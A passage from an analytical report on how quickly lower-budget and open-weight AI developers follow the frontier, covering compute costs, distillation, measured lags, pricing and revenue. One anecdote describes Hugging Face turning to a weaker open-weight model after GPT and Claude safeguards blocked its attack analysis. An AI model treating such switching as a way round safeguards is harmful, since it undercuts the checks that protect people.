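To keep pace, though, a follower that spends $50 million on a run this year would have to spend over $600 million on one two years from now. If its spending stays at $50 million, it still reaches today's frontier after 2.1 years, but the leaders will have advanced by then. Its lag grows by ln s / ln (g × s) years every year, which is more than six months with these numbers.

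The table shows how the results change when costs fall faster. The middle row combines Ho and colleagues' sixfold improvement in methods with a 1.4-fold yearly improvement in chips, and the last row uses MIRI's twentyfold estimate for methods instead. In every case, the follower starts with a tenth of the frontier budget, and frontier budgets grow 3.5-fold a year.

| Yearly fall in cost | Time to reach today's frontier on a constant budget | Lag if the budget keeps pace | Growth in lag each year on a constant budget |
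|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 8.4 times | 13 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 28 times | 8 months | 6 months | 3 months |

The dispute over efficiency matters less for a follower whose budget keeps pace. If the cost of a given capability falls 28-fold a year rather than threefold, that follower's lag is only halved, while the wait for a developer with a constant budget shrinks by two-thirds.

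The calculation covers only the final training run and assumes that followers learn of better methods as soon as leaders do. Secrecy would lengthen the lag, and research spending could too, since Denain and Wu found that final runs accounted for a minority of developers' spending on research compute. But a follower may need fewer experiments because it already knows the result is possible.

A lag of months can still mean a large difference in capability. At the frontier's recent pace on Epoch AI's index, a developer 12 months behind trails by about 14 points, more than the gap between the two models in the earlier ARC-AGI example.

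### Whether small budgets eventually catch up

A developer with a constant budget lags the leader by a longer time each year, but its models may still become almost as good as the leader's. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that this convergence in quality follows from diminishing returns to compute. Its "meek models" are those trained or run on a small budget.

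Their argument uses loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. They take a standard relationship between loss and training compute C:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute reduces loss below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining loss above that floor, so each increase lowers loss by less than the one before.

They then compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on a run with one that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. Both benefit from chips that improve by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms that improve by a factor of 2.8. With these numbers, the difference in loss grows for a little over three years and peaks at about 0.20. It then shrinks to 0.09 after ten years, when the bigger spender is spending more than 300,000 times as much per run, and to 0.01 after twenty.

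The advantage lasts longer if compute reduces loss more slowly. It peaks after about ten years under an older estimate of how compute affects loss. Gundlach and colleagues also converted loss into benchmark scores and again found a gap that opened and then closed.

People who only want to use a model are expected to catch up much sooner than those who want to train one. When running a model becomes ten times cheaper, a user can afford one ten times as large, which takes about 100 times as much compute to train. The gap closes once the user can afford the best model available.

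Up to 2025, the gap on a broad knowledge test between the best model overall and the best model costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens narrowed considerably. The data on training budgets were inconclusive. Gundlach and colleagues had to use model size as a rough proxy for compute, and by that measure the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow.

They also acknowledge that their argument applies less well to models that learn by trial and error or from synthetic data than to models that learn to predict human text. The error in predicting text can fall only so far, but a model that practises a skill may be able to keep improving well past human level.

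### When last year's capability is enough

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) show that whether a developer on a constant budget can catch up with the leader depends on how capability is measured. If the measure has a maximum, as a test score does, the gap eventually closes as both developers approach it. If there is no maximum, the gap closes only when the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. Otherwise, the leader keeps an advantage for as long as its spending grows faster.

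Two models can score nearly the same on short jobs and very differently on long ones. Suppose a follower's model makes a mistake on 1% of the steps in a job and the leader's on 0.1%, and that any mistake ruins the job. On a ten-step job, the follower succeeds 90% of the time and the leader 99%. On a 500-step job, the follower succeeds less than 1% of the time and the leader 61%. If both error rates then fall tenfold, the follower reaches 61% on the 500-step job, but the leader now reaches 61% on a 5,000-step job.

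Last year's model is enough for someone whose needs stay the same. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a voice-controlled application that only has to recognise a fixed set of commands. A content filter that already catches most harmful phrases also gains little from a better model. But for a software company that wants to hand ever longer projects to a model, an older one may be a poor substitute even if it scores almost as well on tests as a newer one.

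Competition can also make a small advantage valuable. A chess engine on a cheap phone can beat the world champion, but it may still lose to an engine running on more powerful hardware. Trading and litigation are somewhat similar because the reward depends on doing better than an opponent. In such markets, cheaper training lets more developers build good models, but a good model is not enough to win if a competitor has a better one.

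If customers mostly stopped caring about improvements at the frontier, the leaders would struggle to pay for larger training runs. Fogelson and colleagues point out that the compute gap might then shrink too. Revenue has so far grown fast enough to support the spending, which suggests that many customers, or at least the investors betting on them, still value having the best model. This is a serious problem for the view that falling costs will end concentration at the frontier, but not for the weaker claim that more organisations will be able to train models as good as today's best.

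The danger from some capabilities may depend only on whether a model reaches a fixed level. A model that can guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon does not become harmless when someone builds a better one. The access effect would gradually put such a model within reach of developers with small budgets, even if the leaders remained far ahead. If the training cost fell threefold each year, an organisation with a constant budget of one hundredth of the original cost could build the model after 4.2 years.

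Leaders could use that time to prepare defences. In cybersecurity, a more advanced model might find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model helped design.

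## The case that followers can stay close with far less computing power

The 12-month lag calculated above is for a developer that always spends a tenth as much as the leader and gains exactly as much from better chips and methods. But a follower can also learn from what the leader has already built. If that gives it savings the leader can't make, the lag should be shorter.

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho examines how closely companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute can follow them. That gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A follower can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each can save compute, but if the leaders save just as much, they are still ten times ahead.

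### Inventing and copying better methods

Researchers with little compute have a reason to try risky ideas for using less. DeepSeek, for example, found ways to reduce the memory a model needs to handle long texts and the compute needed for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. A leading developer may stick to proven methods because a failed run costs it many times more.

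Ho still thinks the leaders are more likely to innovate faster, because testing a new method takes a lot of compute and the leaders can pay for the best researchers. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power. Many of the most important advances, including reasoning models, came from companies with plenty of compute.

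According to Interconnects, a newsletter that covers open-weight models, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI claims that Kimi K3, its July 2026 model, is about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, which it released a year earlier. The older estimate for the whole field was that efficiency tripled each year from pre-training improvements alone. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but Moonshot's is no evidence that this strong follower is gaining on the leaders through better methods.

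A follower who copies a leader doesn't have to find out what works from scratch. Within seven months of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team had built a similar system while knowing only the outlines of the original design. It used roughly half as much compute as AlphaFold 2 and scored 80% on a standard measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%. Reasoning models spread in a similar way. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with 4 × 10^24 operations, and guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many.

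Ho doubts that copying can close a tenfold gap. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Leaders can copy followers too, most easily when the followers publish their models and methods. MiniMax and Z.ai still use more compute for experiments than for final runs, so copying hasn't removed their need to do their own research.

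### Training on a leader's outputs

Distillation favours followers more clearly, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. DeepSeek demonstrated the technique by training several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models on 800,000 examples, about 4 billion tokens in all. The table compares these models with R1 on competition mathematics (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and difficult science questions (GPQA). Active parameters are the ones a model uses for any single token.

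| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model keeps 95% of R1's score on MATH but only 69% of its score on the science questions. Distillation therefore looks much more effective for one narrow skill than for a general-purpose model.

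These small models also took more computing power than their size suggests, if Alibaba's earlier pre-training is counted. Epoch AI estimates that training the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model took 1.6 × 10^24 operations, 40% of its estimate for R1.

The evidence from broader sets of tests is thin. Olmo 3, a fully open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of its training method, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people who compared their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time, though GPT-5 mini does much worse on some other tests. From this, Ho tentatively concludes that distillation can narrow a tenfold compute gap several-fold but probably can't close it.

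Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. At 10,000 tokens each, that would be 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. Anthropic competes with all three companies, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much distillation improved their models.

In *Open models recap*, Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, and Florian Brand, an engineer, think that distillation, which trains a model on worked answers from a stronger one, matters less than it used to. It is useful early in post-training, but they say a model now gains its most valuable skills from reinforcement learning on its own attempts. One large run can involve tens of millions of attempts, and having a leader's model grade them all would be slow and extremely expensive. Researchers also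 haven't found that the strongest model makes the best teacher. Lambert thinks samples from a leader's model might save a follower a few months in a particular field.

So far, few developers have come close to matching the best Chinese open-weight models, even though anyone can train on their outputs, which suggests that distillation alone is not enough.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

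The best-known evidence that followers need little money is the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for training V3, the base model for R1. When R1 came out in January 2025, many investors took the figure to mean that frontier AI had become cheap, and chip companies' share prices fell sharply.

DeepSeek's technical report for V3 calculated the figure by multiplying about 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 per hour. This covered the final training run, including post-training, but not earlier research and experiments, staff, or the later work on R1. If V3's final run made up the same share of research compute as Denain and Wu estimated for Z.ai and MiniMax, between 12% and 23%, the total compute cost would be roughly $25 million to $46 million, excluding salaries.

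V3 also largely continued an existing trend, and most of its compute saving over GPT-4 came from being released later. It used about a sixth as much compute as GPT-4 and scores about 7 points higher on the ECI, but it came out 21 months later. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls almost sevenfold in 21 months. DeepSeek did somewhat better than this trend, since V3 was the stronger model.

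R1 is more impressive because it came out only about four months after OpenAI's first preview of o1 and a month after the full version. If Epoch AI's guess about o1 is right, DeepSeek had nearly matched a current frontier model with a tenth of the compute.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have both measured how far followers trail the frontier.

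| Models and test | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Open-weight models, ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Chinese models, ECI | From 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight models, AISI's cyber tests | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight models, Epoch AI's cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

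The shortest lags come from a generous definition of catching up. For each day from January to May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. An open-weight model counted as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of simulations that allowed for uncertainty in the scores. When Epoch required its central score to be higher, the lag grew from four months to six.

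The gap in scores also suggests a longer lag. It averaged 8 points over those months, and the frontier, advancing at 14 points a year, takes about seven months to gain that much. By the same calculation, the 7-point gap that Epoch AI found for the earlier period equals a lag of six months. Six or seven months is therefore probably a fairer estimate than three or four.

For Chinese models, Epoch AI treated scores within one point of each other as equal. The longest lag, 14 months, ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the Chinese and open-weight comparisons now largely cover the same models. The two comparisons differed more in earlier years because the best open-weight models were usually Meta's.

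AISI runs its own cyber tests, which measure skills that matter for security. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

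AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap appeared to be closing. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but rated it significantly below the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its findings, puts the October 2026 lag at 6 to 7 months for a newer model, GLM-5.3.

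All these figures measure the time since the frontier had the follower's present score. A follower can take longer than that to reach today's frontier if a leader has just made a large advance. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 estimated an ECI of 161 for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic made available to selected users in April 2026. On current trends, Chinese models would reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after that release.

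### Why the lag is shorter than a year

The 12-month prediction assumes that leader and follower both raise their budgets 3.5-fold a year, and it uses the slowest of the earlier estimates of how fast the cost of a given capability falls. With the same budget growth and the middle estimate, an 8.4-fold fall in cost each year, the follower's budget goes about 29 times as far after a year (8.4 × 3.5). A tenfold spending gap then implies a lag of about eight months, slightly above the measured six or seven. Faster progress than the older figures suggested may therefore explain part of the difference between the predicted and measured lags.

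Imitation could account for the rest. If distillation and copying reduced an effective tenfold gap to threefold, even the slow estimate would give a lag of five to six months. The lag alone can't show which explanation is right, because faster general progress and better imitation both shorten it.

Comparing individual models provides a little more evidence. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about an eleventh of Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) less than six months after GPT-5 scored 150. If better methods alone explained this, the compute needed for a given capability would have to be falling much faster than 20-fold a year, even allowing for the two-point difference. Either Moonshot learned a lot from the leaders or Kimi K2.5's score overstates how good the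 model is.

There is some evidence that benchmark scores overstate how close followers are. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to public tests. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, made a similar complaint and put the real gap at about six months. But tuning to popular benchmarks is unlikely to explain the results of AISI's cyber tests, which show a similar lag. Tuning may well make the gap look a few months shorter than it is, but it probably doesn't hide a gap of several years.

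The difference in compute may also be smaller than tenfold for the strongest followers. MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish accounts, but their Chinese competitors may have more chips. Lambert and Brand point out that Chinese developers serve far fewer customers than OpenAI or Anthropic, so they can use a larger share of their chips for research and training. They also believe that these companies' supply of compute has grown a lot, partly because the companies have found ways around export controls, though neither can say by how much. If they are right, some followers have stayed close by acquiring more compute rather than by needing less.

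### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, making it by far the largest open-weight model to date. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that it might rival the best American systems at a fraction of the cost.

In early independent testing, K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combination of benchmarks, just behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Counterpoint Research (2026) noted that K3 also beat both on a leaderboard for building web pages. Moonshot acknowledged that the two American models were still better overall.

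How close K3 came to the frontier depends heavily on the measure. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. Tasks for AI agents and short programming problems make up 58% of that index, and K3 is good at both. On the ECI, which gives more credit for difficult tests, scaling01's preliminary estimate of K3's score was 155.5, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. Fable 5 scored 160, which implies a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

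Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought tuning might explain this unevenness. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) described some brittleness that made him suspect Moonshot had focused on benchmarks at the expense of general ability. His company competes with Moonshot, but Brand's experience of programming with K3 is broadly consistent with that suspicion. He found its code simpler and easier to read than that of OpenAI's models, but it missed unusual cases that theirs caught. He rated K3 level with GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, which were about three to four months old.

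Interconnects took K3 as proof that Chinese developers can do more than copy, and argued that distillation from closed models had contributed little to it. This is plausible, since training a model of this size well takes great engineering skill. K3's scores show that a company with far less money than OpenAI or Anthropic could come within about five months of them. But it is unclear how much compute K3 took, so the scores can't show how much Moonshot achieved with less compute.

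Release dates affect that comparison too. In July, scaling01 suspected that both American companies had already finished stronger models and were holding them back. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, so K3's July rank is a poor guide to how far it now trails. By October, GLM-5.3 had overtaken K3 as the leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index.

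### A gap that opens and closes

The lag between leaders and followers can vary widely around its average. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They test each era's models on the benchmarks that mattered at the time. In their account, a leader begins an era by jumping ahead with a new kind of model. Others then work out how it did so and close the gap, until the next advance reopens it.

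The second era began with OpenAI's preview of o1 in September 2024. R1 soon came within 12 points of it on a composite score, and an updated R1 closed the gap 8.5 months after the preview. The third era, in which models carry out long tasks as agents, began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Kimi K2.6 passed it 4.8 months later. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that open-weight models take half as long to catch up in each new era as in the one before.

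Three eras are too few to establish a trend, and the result depends on which model counts as the start of each one. GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, OpenAI's flagship when the third era began. That is down from 8.5 months, but not half as long. A follower that passes an era's first model may also still be behind the frontier. By the time GLM-5.2 came out, OpenAI and Anthropic had released GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Benchmarks may miss part of the difference as well. K3 beats Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's composite score, but the firm's staff still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it.

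The idea of a cycle is consistent with how followers catch up. They can copy a method only after someone has shown that it works, and they can distil a model only while they have access to it. Ho warns that leaders could restrict their most powerful models to internal use or selected customers, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos Preview. They could also use those models to speed up their own research. Followers would still learn that a new capability was possible, but they would have to work out more of the method themselves, with less compute for experiments.

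## The case that open-weight releases offset concentration, and its limits

Nearly all the developers that have stayed within months of the frontier publish their models' parameters, or weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run, adapt or sell access to those models. A few organisations may still do all the expensive training, but they no longer decide who uses the resulting models or what it costs to use them.

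The price of using an open-weight model tends to stay close to the cost of running it, because any cloud company can host it. That also limits what a closed developer can charge. Suppose an open-weight model does a job for 50 cents, and a customer thinks a closed model's better work is worth $2 more. The closed developer can charge up to $2.50. If the next open release halves the difference in quality, the limit drops to about $1.50.

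Other companies can quickly start hosting a model once its weights are public. Zhang (张), in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, a Chinese summary of research by Epoch AI, gives the example of Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models. Z.ai published the weights on 26 August 2026 and began selling access at half price the same day. It had 12 competitors a day later and 26 by mid-September, eight of them cheaper. In 20 days, Z.ai's share of the model's traffic fell from 88% to 22%, while total use of the model grew by 17%.

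Closed developers have also cut prices or dropped planned increases. The Business Times' *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* reports that OpenAI decided to cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, while Anthropic dropped a planned price rise for Claude Sonnet 5. Lower running costs could explain part of OpenAI's cuts. Anthropic's decision looks more like a response to competing models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which cost less than half as much as Sonnet 5 per output token.

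Users of open weights also don't need a developer's permission for each task. Lambert and Brand recount that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, was investigating an attack on its systems in July 2026 when the safeguards on GPT and Claude blocked the analysis. Hugging Face used a weaker GLM model instead.

### What OpenRouter's rankings measure

In mid-July 2026, open-weight models from five Chinese companies (Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai) held the top five places on OpenRouter by weekly tokens, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. Chinese models still led in the week to 22 November, with six of the top nine places, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Those six accounted for 111 trillion tokens, compared with 19 trillion for the three American models. A year earlier, only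 one Chinese model was in the top nine.

But OpenRouter is a poor sample of the market. Its figures leave out consumer apps, requests that customers send directly to a developer or cloud platform, and models that companies run on their own hardware. Leaving out direct sales probably overstates the share of open-weight models, because someone who only wants Claude can buy it from Anthropic, while OpenRouter is most useful to people who switch between models. Leaving out private hardware understates that share, because most companies can run only open-weight models there. OpenRouter's customers also have unusual needs. Programming grew from 11% of its tokens to more than half during 2025, according to ITC.ua's *Китайские ИИ-модели захватили 61% глобального рынка*.

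Counting tokens also hides large differences in price. In February 2026, a million output tokens cost $1.10 from MiniMax's M2.5 and $25 from Claude Opus 4.6. Exame's *OpenAI e Anthropic faturam 10 vezes mais que todas as IAs chinesas* (2026) reports that Anthropic handled 14.8% of OpenRouter's tokens but received more than half of the spending. Its tokens therefore sold, on average, for at least about six times as much as everyone else's.

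Closed developers could lose nearly all routine queries to open models and still earn most of the revenue. One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries, and Mozilla's technology chief said cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less. If the remaining 5% each cost 50 times as much as the others, they would bring in about 72% of the revenue.

### What a release transfers

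An open-weight release gives each recipient a working copy that the developer can't take back. The recipient can train it further, as DeepSeek did with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, or distil it into another model. Lambert says researchers now design many of their language-model experiments around Alibaba's small Qwen models.

Recipients' legal rights depend on the licence. Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including resale. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires a company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million to make a separate agreement with Moonshot first. Tencent's earlier licences excluded users in the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea.

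Most open-weight releases leave out the training data, the full training method and the results of failed experiments. Olmo 3 is an exception, because its developer also published the data and code. With weights alone, a company can adapt a model but can't easily work out how to build its successor, and it has no more computing power than before. A modest amount of further training may produce an excellent model for one field, but a new general-purpose model still requires the budget of a frontier developer or a strong follower. If releases stopped, existing copies would keep working but fall behind the frontier.

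The largest open-weight models are also hard to run. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill 44 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each. Brand said just loading the model takes an entire server of Nvidia's B300 chips, and he expected a lot of engineering before anyone could train it further. Lambert thought the extra work might delay large-scale use by a month, which would make the lag for customers longer than release dates suggest.

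Few organisations have enough work to keep such a server busy, so most will buy access from a host. Open weights give them a choice of hosts, which helps protect them against high prices. But hosts need data centres, and the largest owners of data centres are the hyperscalers. A release can therefore weaken the developer's control over a model while leaving the market for computing power as concentrated as before.

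### Who pays for open models, and why

The companies that pay to train open models have quite different reasons for doing so.

Nvidia expects its open Nemotron models to increase demand for its chips. Alibaba, which owns a large cloud business, has a similar interest. Bamboo Works' *Where China's AI models really make money* describes how Chinese companies earn money from cloud platforms, project contracts and computing use rather than mainly from subscriptions. Lambert thinks Alibaba's small Qwen models have been very successful at attracting developers who may later become cloud customers.

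In a 2024 essay in favour of open models, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that selling access to models wasn't the company's business and that he didn't want to depend on a competitor's closed platform. OpenAI does sell access, so it has more to lose from open releases. It released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025 but kept its best models closed, so it can keep selling access to those while reaching customers who insist on running a model themselves. The French company Mistral sells customised models and help with running them privately, and its open releases advertise those services.

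DeepSeek began as part of a hedge fund, which could pay for research without much revenue from customers. Moonshot relies on investors, and its open models have helped the once little-known start-up attract worldwide attention. Moonshot's valuation rose from about $4 billion at the end of 2025 to $50 billion in August 2026, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), a Chinese news summary of a report by the research firm Rhodium Group.

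A developer with these motives can still decide not to release the weights of its next model. In April 2026, less than two years after Zuckerberg's essay, Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. In August it released the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer.

Alibaba has also gone back and forth on open releases. Antena 3's *Nici măcar giganţii AI ai Chinei nu-şi dau seama cum să facă*, citing The New York Times, reports that the company began charging for access to its best models. The newsletter AI Proem's *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine* says that the leader of the Qwen team, Lin Junyang, left after clashing with Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who wanted to make more money from AI. Lin reportedly favoured open releases. Yet by July 2026 Alibaba had announced that its next large model would be open-weight. Baidu, a Chinese search company, made a similar shift earlier,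 releasing the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in 2025 after its founder, Robin Li, had argued for closed models.

Governments could also cut off the supply of open-weight models. Chinese President Xi Jinping publicly committed to openness in July 2026, but The Business Times cites a Reuters report that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to advanced models. In the United States, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese developers could face sanctions if an investigation found that their open-weight models involved intellectual property theft.

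### Whether open releases can pay for the next model

As training costs rise, the income of the companies that sponsor open-weight releases matters more. Epoch AI's October 2026 report, *How do Chinese AI companies make money?*, estimated the annualised revenue of six leading Chinese developers, most of which publish weights for major models. Zhang gives the September figures, which Epoch AI compared with those for OpenAI and Anthropic.

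| Company | Annualised AI revenue |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |

The six Chinese companies together earn $11 billion, about a tenth as much as the two American ones. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of model access, so they leave out some of the benefit to the rest of each business. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

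Open weights aren't the only reason for the difference. About 6% of the people who used MiniMax's apps in 2025 paid for them, a share similar to ChatGPT's, but Chinese subscriptions are often much cheaper. Still, publishing the weights clearly reduces developers' sales. Epoch AI estimated that only about 8% of customers' spending on DeepSeek's models went to DeepSeek. In mid-September, one of the other companies hosting its V4 Pro model charged 87% less than DeepSeek's official price, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli yapay zekâlar kullanımda zirvedeler ama gelir üretmekte zorlanıyorlar*.

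Z.ai's accounts give a rough idea of how much training such sales can pay for. In the first half of 2026, its gross margin on selling access to models, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, was 24.6%. At that margin, $1.8 billion of revenue would leave about $440 million a year for everything else. If Z.ai spent all of that on research compute, and final runs took 12.3% of the total, as Denain and Wu estimated for an earlier period, it would spend about $55 million a year on final runs. That is roughly what Meta spent on Llama 3.1-405B in 2024 and about a ninth of the cost of Grok 4. A follower can do a lot with that amount as methods improve, but spending this much on compute would leave Z.ai no money for salaries.

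Revenue is growing fast, so this estimate could soon be out of date. Z.ai's annualised revenue was only $74 million in January 2026. DeepSeek also shows that an open developer can have healthy margins. Epoch AI estimated its gross margin on access to its V4 models at 70% to 80%, which Zhang attributes partly to efficient serving. DeepSeek raised its prices in August and still topped OpenRouter's rankings in October (Global Times, *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*). Some customers evidently choose a model or its original provider for reasons other than price.

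For now, investors are paying for much of the training. MiniMax's research and development costs were 2.5 times its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026). Rhodium found that Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot had raised 179 billion yuan (more than $25 billion) in the first eight months of the year, up from about 9 billion yuan in all of 2025. The 2026 total is over five times their combined annualised revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic also depend on investors, but they have far more revenue.

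Logan Wright, a co-author of the Rhodium report, told CNBC that the Chinese developers would rely heavily on a favourable stock market. According to TVN24's *Chińskiej AI przybywa klientów ale to Amerykanie pokazują jak tą technologię komercjalizować*, he also doubted that the Chinese government would fund them directly, although state-linked investors have put a lot of money into chips and servers.

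Moonshot is seeking licence fees of up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from offering K3. If a developer received 8% of spending on its models directly, as DeepSeek does, and 30% of the rest from other hosts, it would receive almost 36% of the total. That could make open releases much easier to sustain. But a host that already charges little more than its running costs would have to raise its price or drop the model. The courts may also have to decide whether copyright protects model weights. If such licences work, they will fund training by limiting some of the freedom to resell that keeps prices low.

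### Are models becoming a commodity?

In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that expensive training no longer gives a developer a lasting advantage, because open models now perform well enough for most uses, the main training methods are public, and customers can switch providers in an afternoon. On this view, models are becoming interchangeable commodities, so competition pushes their price towards the cost of running them. Most of the profit goes to companies with something harder to copy, such as a hospital's patient records or a long history of reliable service. Grogan compares model developers to railway companies, which often made less money from the lines they built than their customers did.

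Grogan also thinks that finance has exaggerated the cost of reaching the frontier. Amazon, for example, invested in Anthropic, which then spent much of its capital on Amazon's cloud. An investor that also sells computing power has little reason to discourage spending. Grogan's main evidence that developers could have spent far less is DeepSeek's figure of under $6 million, which covered only a final training run. But developers seem to want more compute even when their investors don't sell it. Z.ai has no cloud company in the role that Amazon plays for Anthropic, yet it planned to spend most of the money from its January 2026 share sale on better models, mainly by buying more chips.

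Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) found that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and August. If frontier models were already interchangeable, the two companies should have struggled to raise their revenue as open models improved. Rhodium estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 65%, which is hard to reconcile with prices close to running costs. Grogan wrote in March, before most of the revenue growth. His argument is stronger for older capabilities. The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen quickly, and open-weight hosts are probably one reason.

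Grogan's argument also gives a reason to doubt that open releases will keep offsetting concentration. If prices do fall to running costs, developers that give away their best models will find it especially hard to recover the cost of training them. New open models would then depend even more on companies such as Nvidia and Alibaba, which can earn the money back by selling chips or cloud computing.

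## How concentrated frontier AI is by each measure

How concentrated frontier AI looks depends on whether one measures chip ownership, model performance or revenue. Five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but the five largest American frontier developers probably used less than half of it. Only three companies have held the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since March 2023. Two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, earn far more from AI than any Chinese developer.

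Economists often summarise concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares in per cent. For four firms with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the calculation is

HHI = 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000

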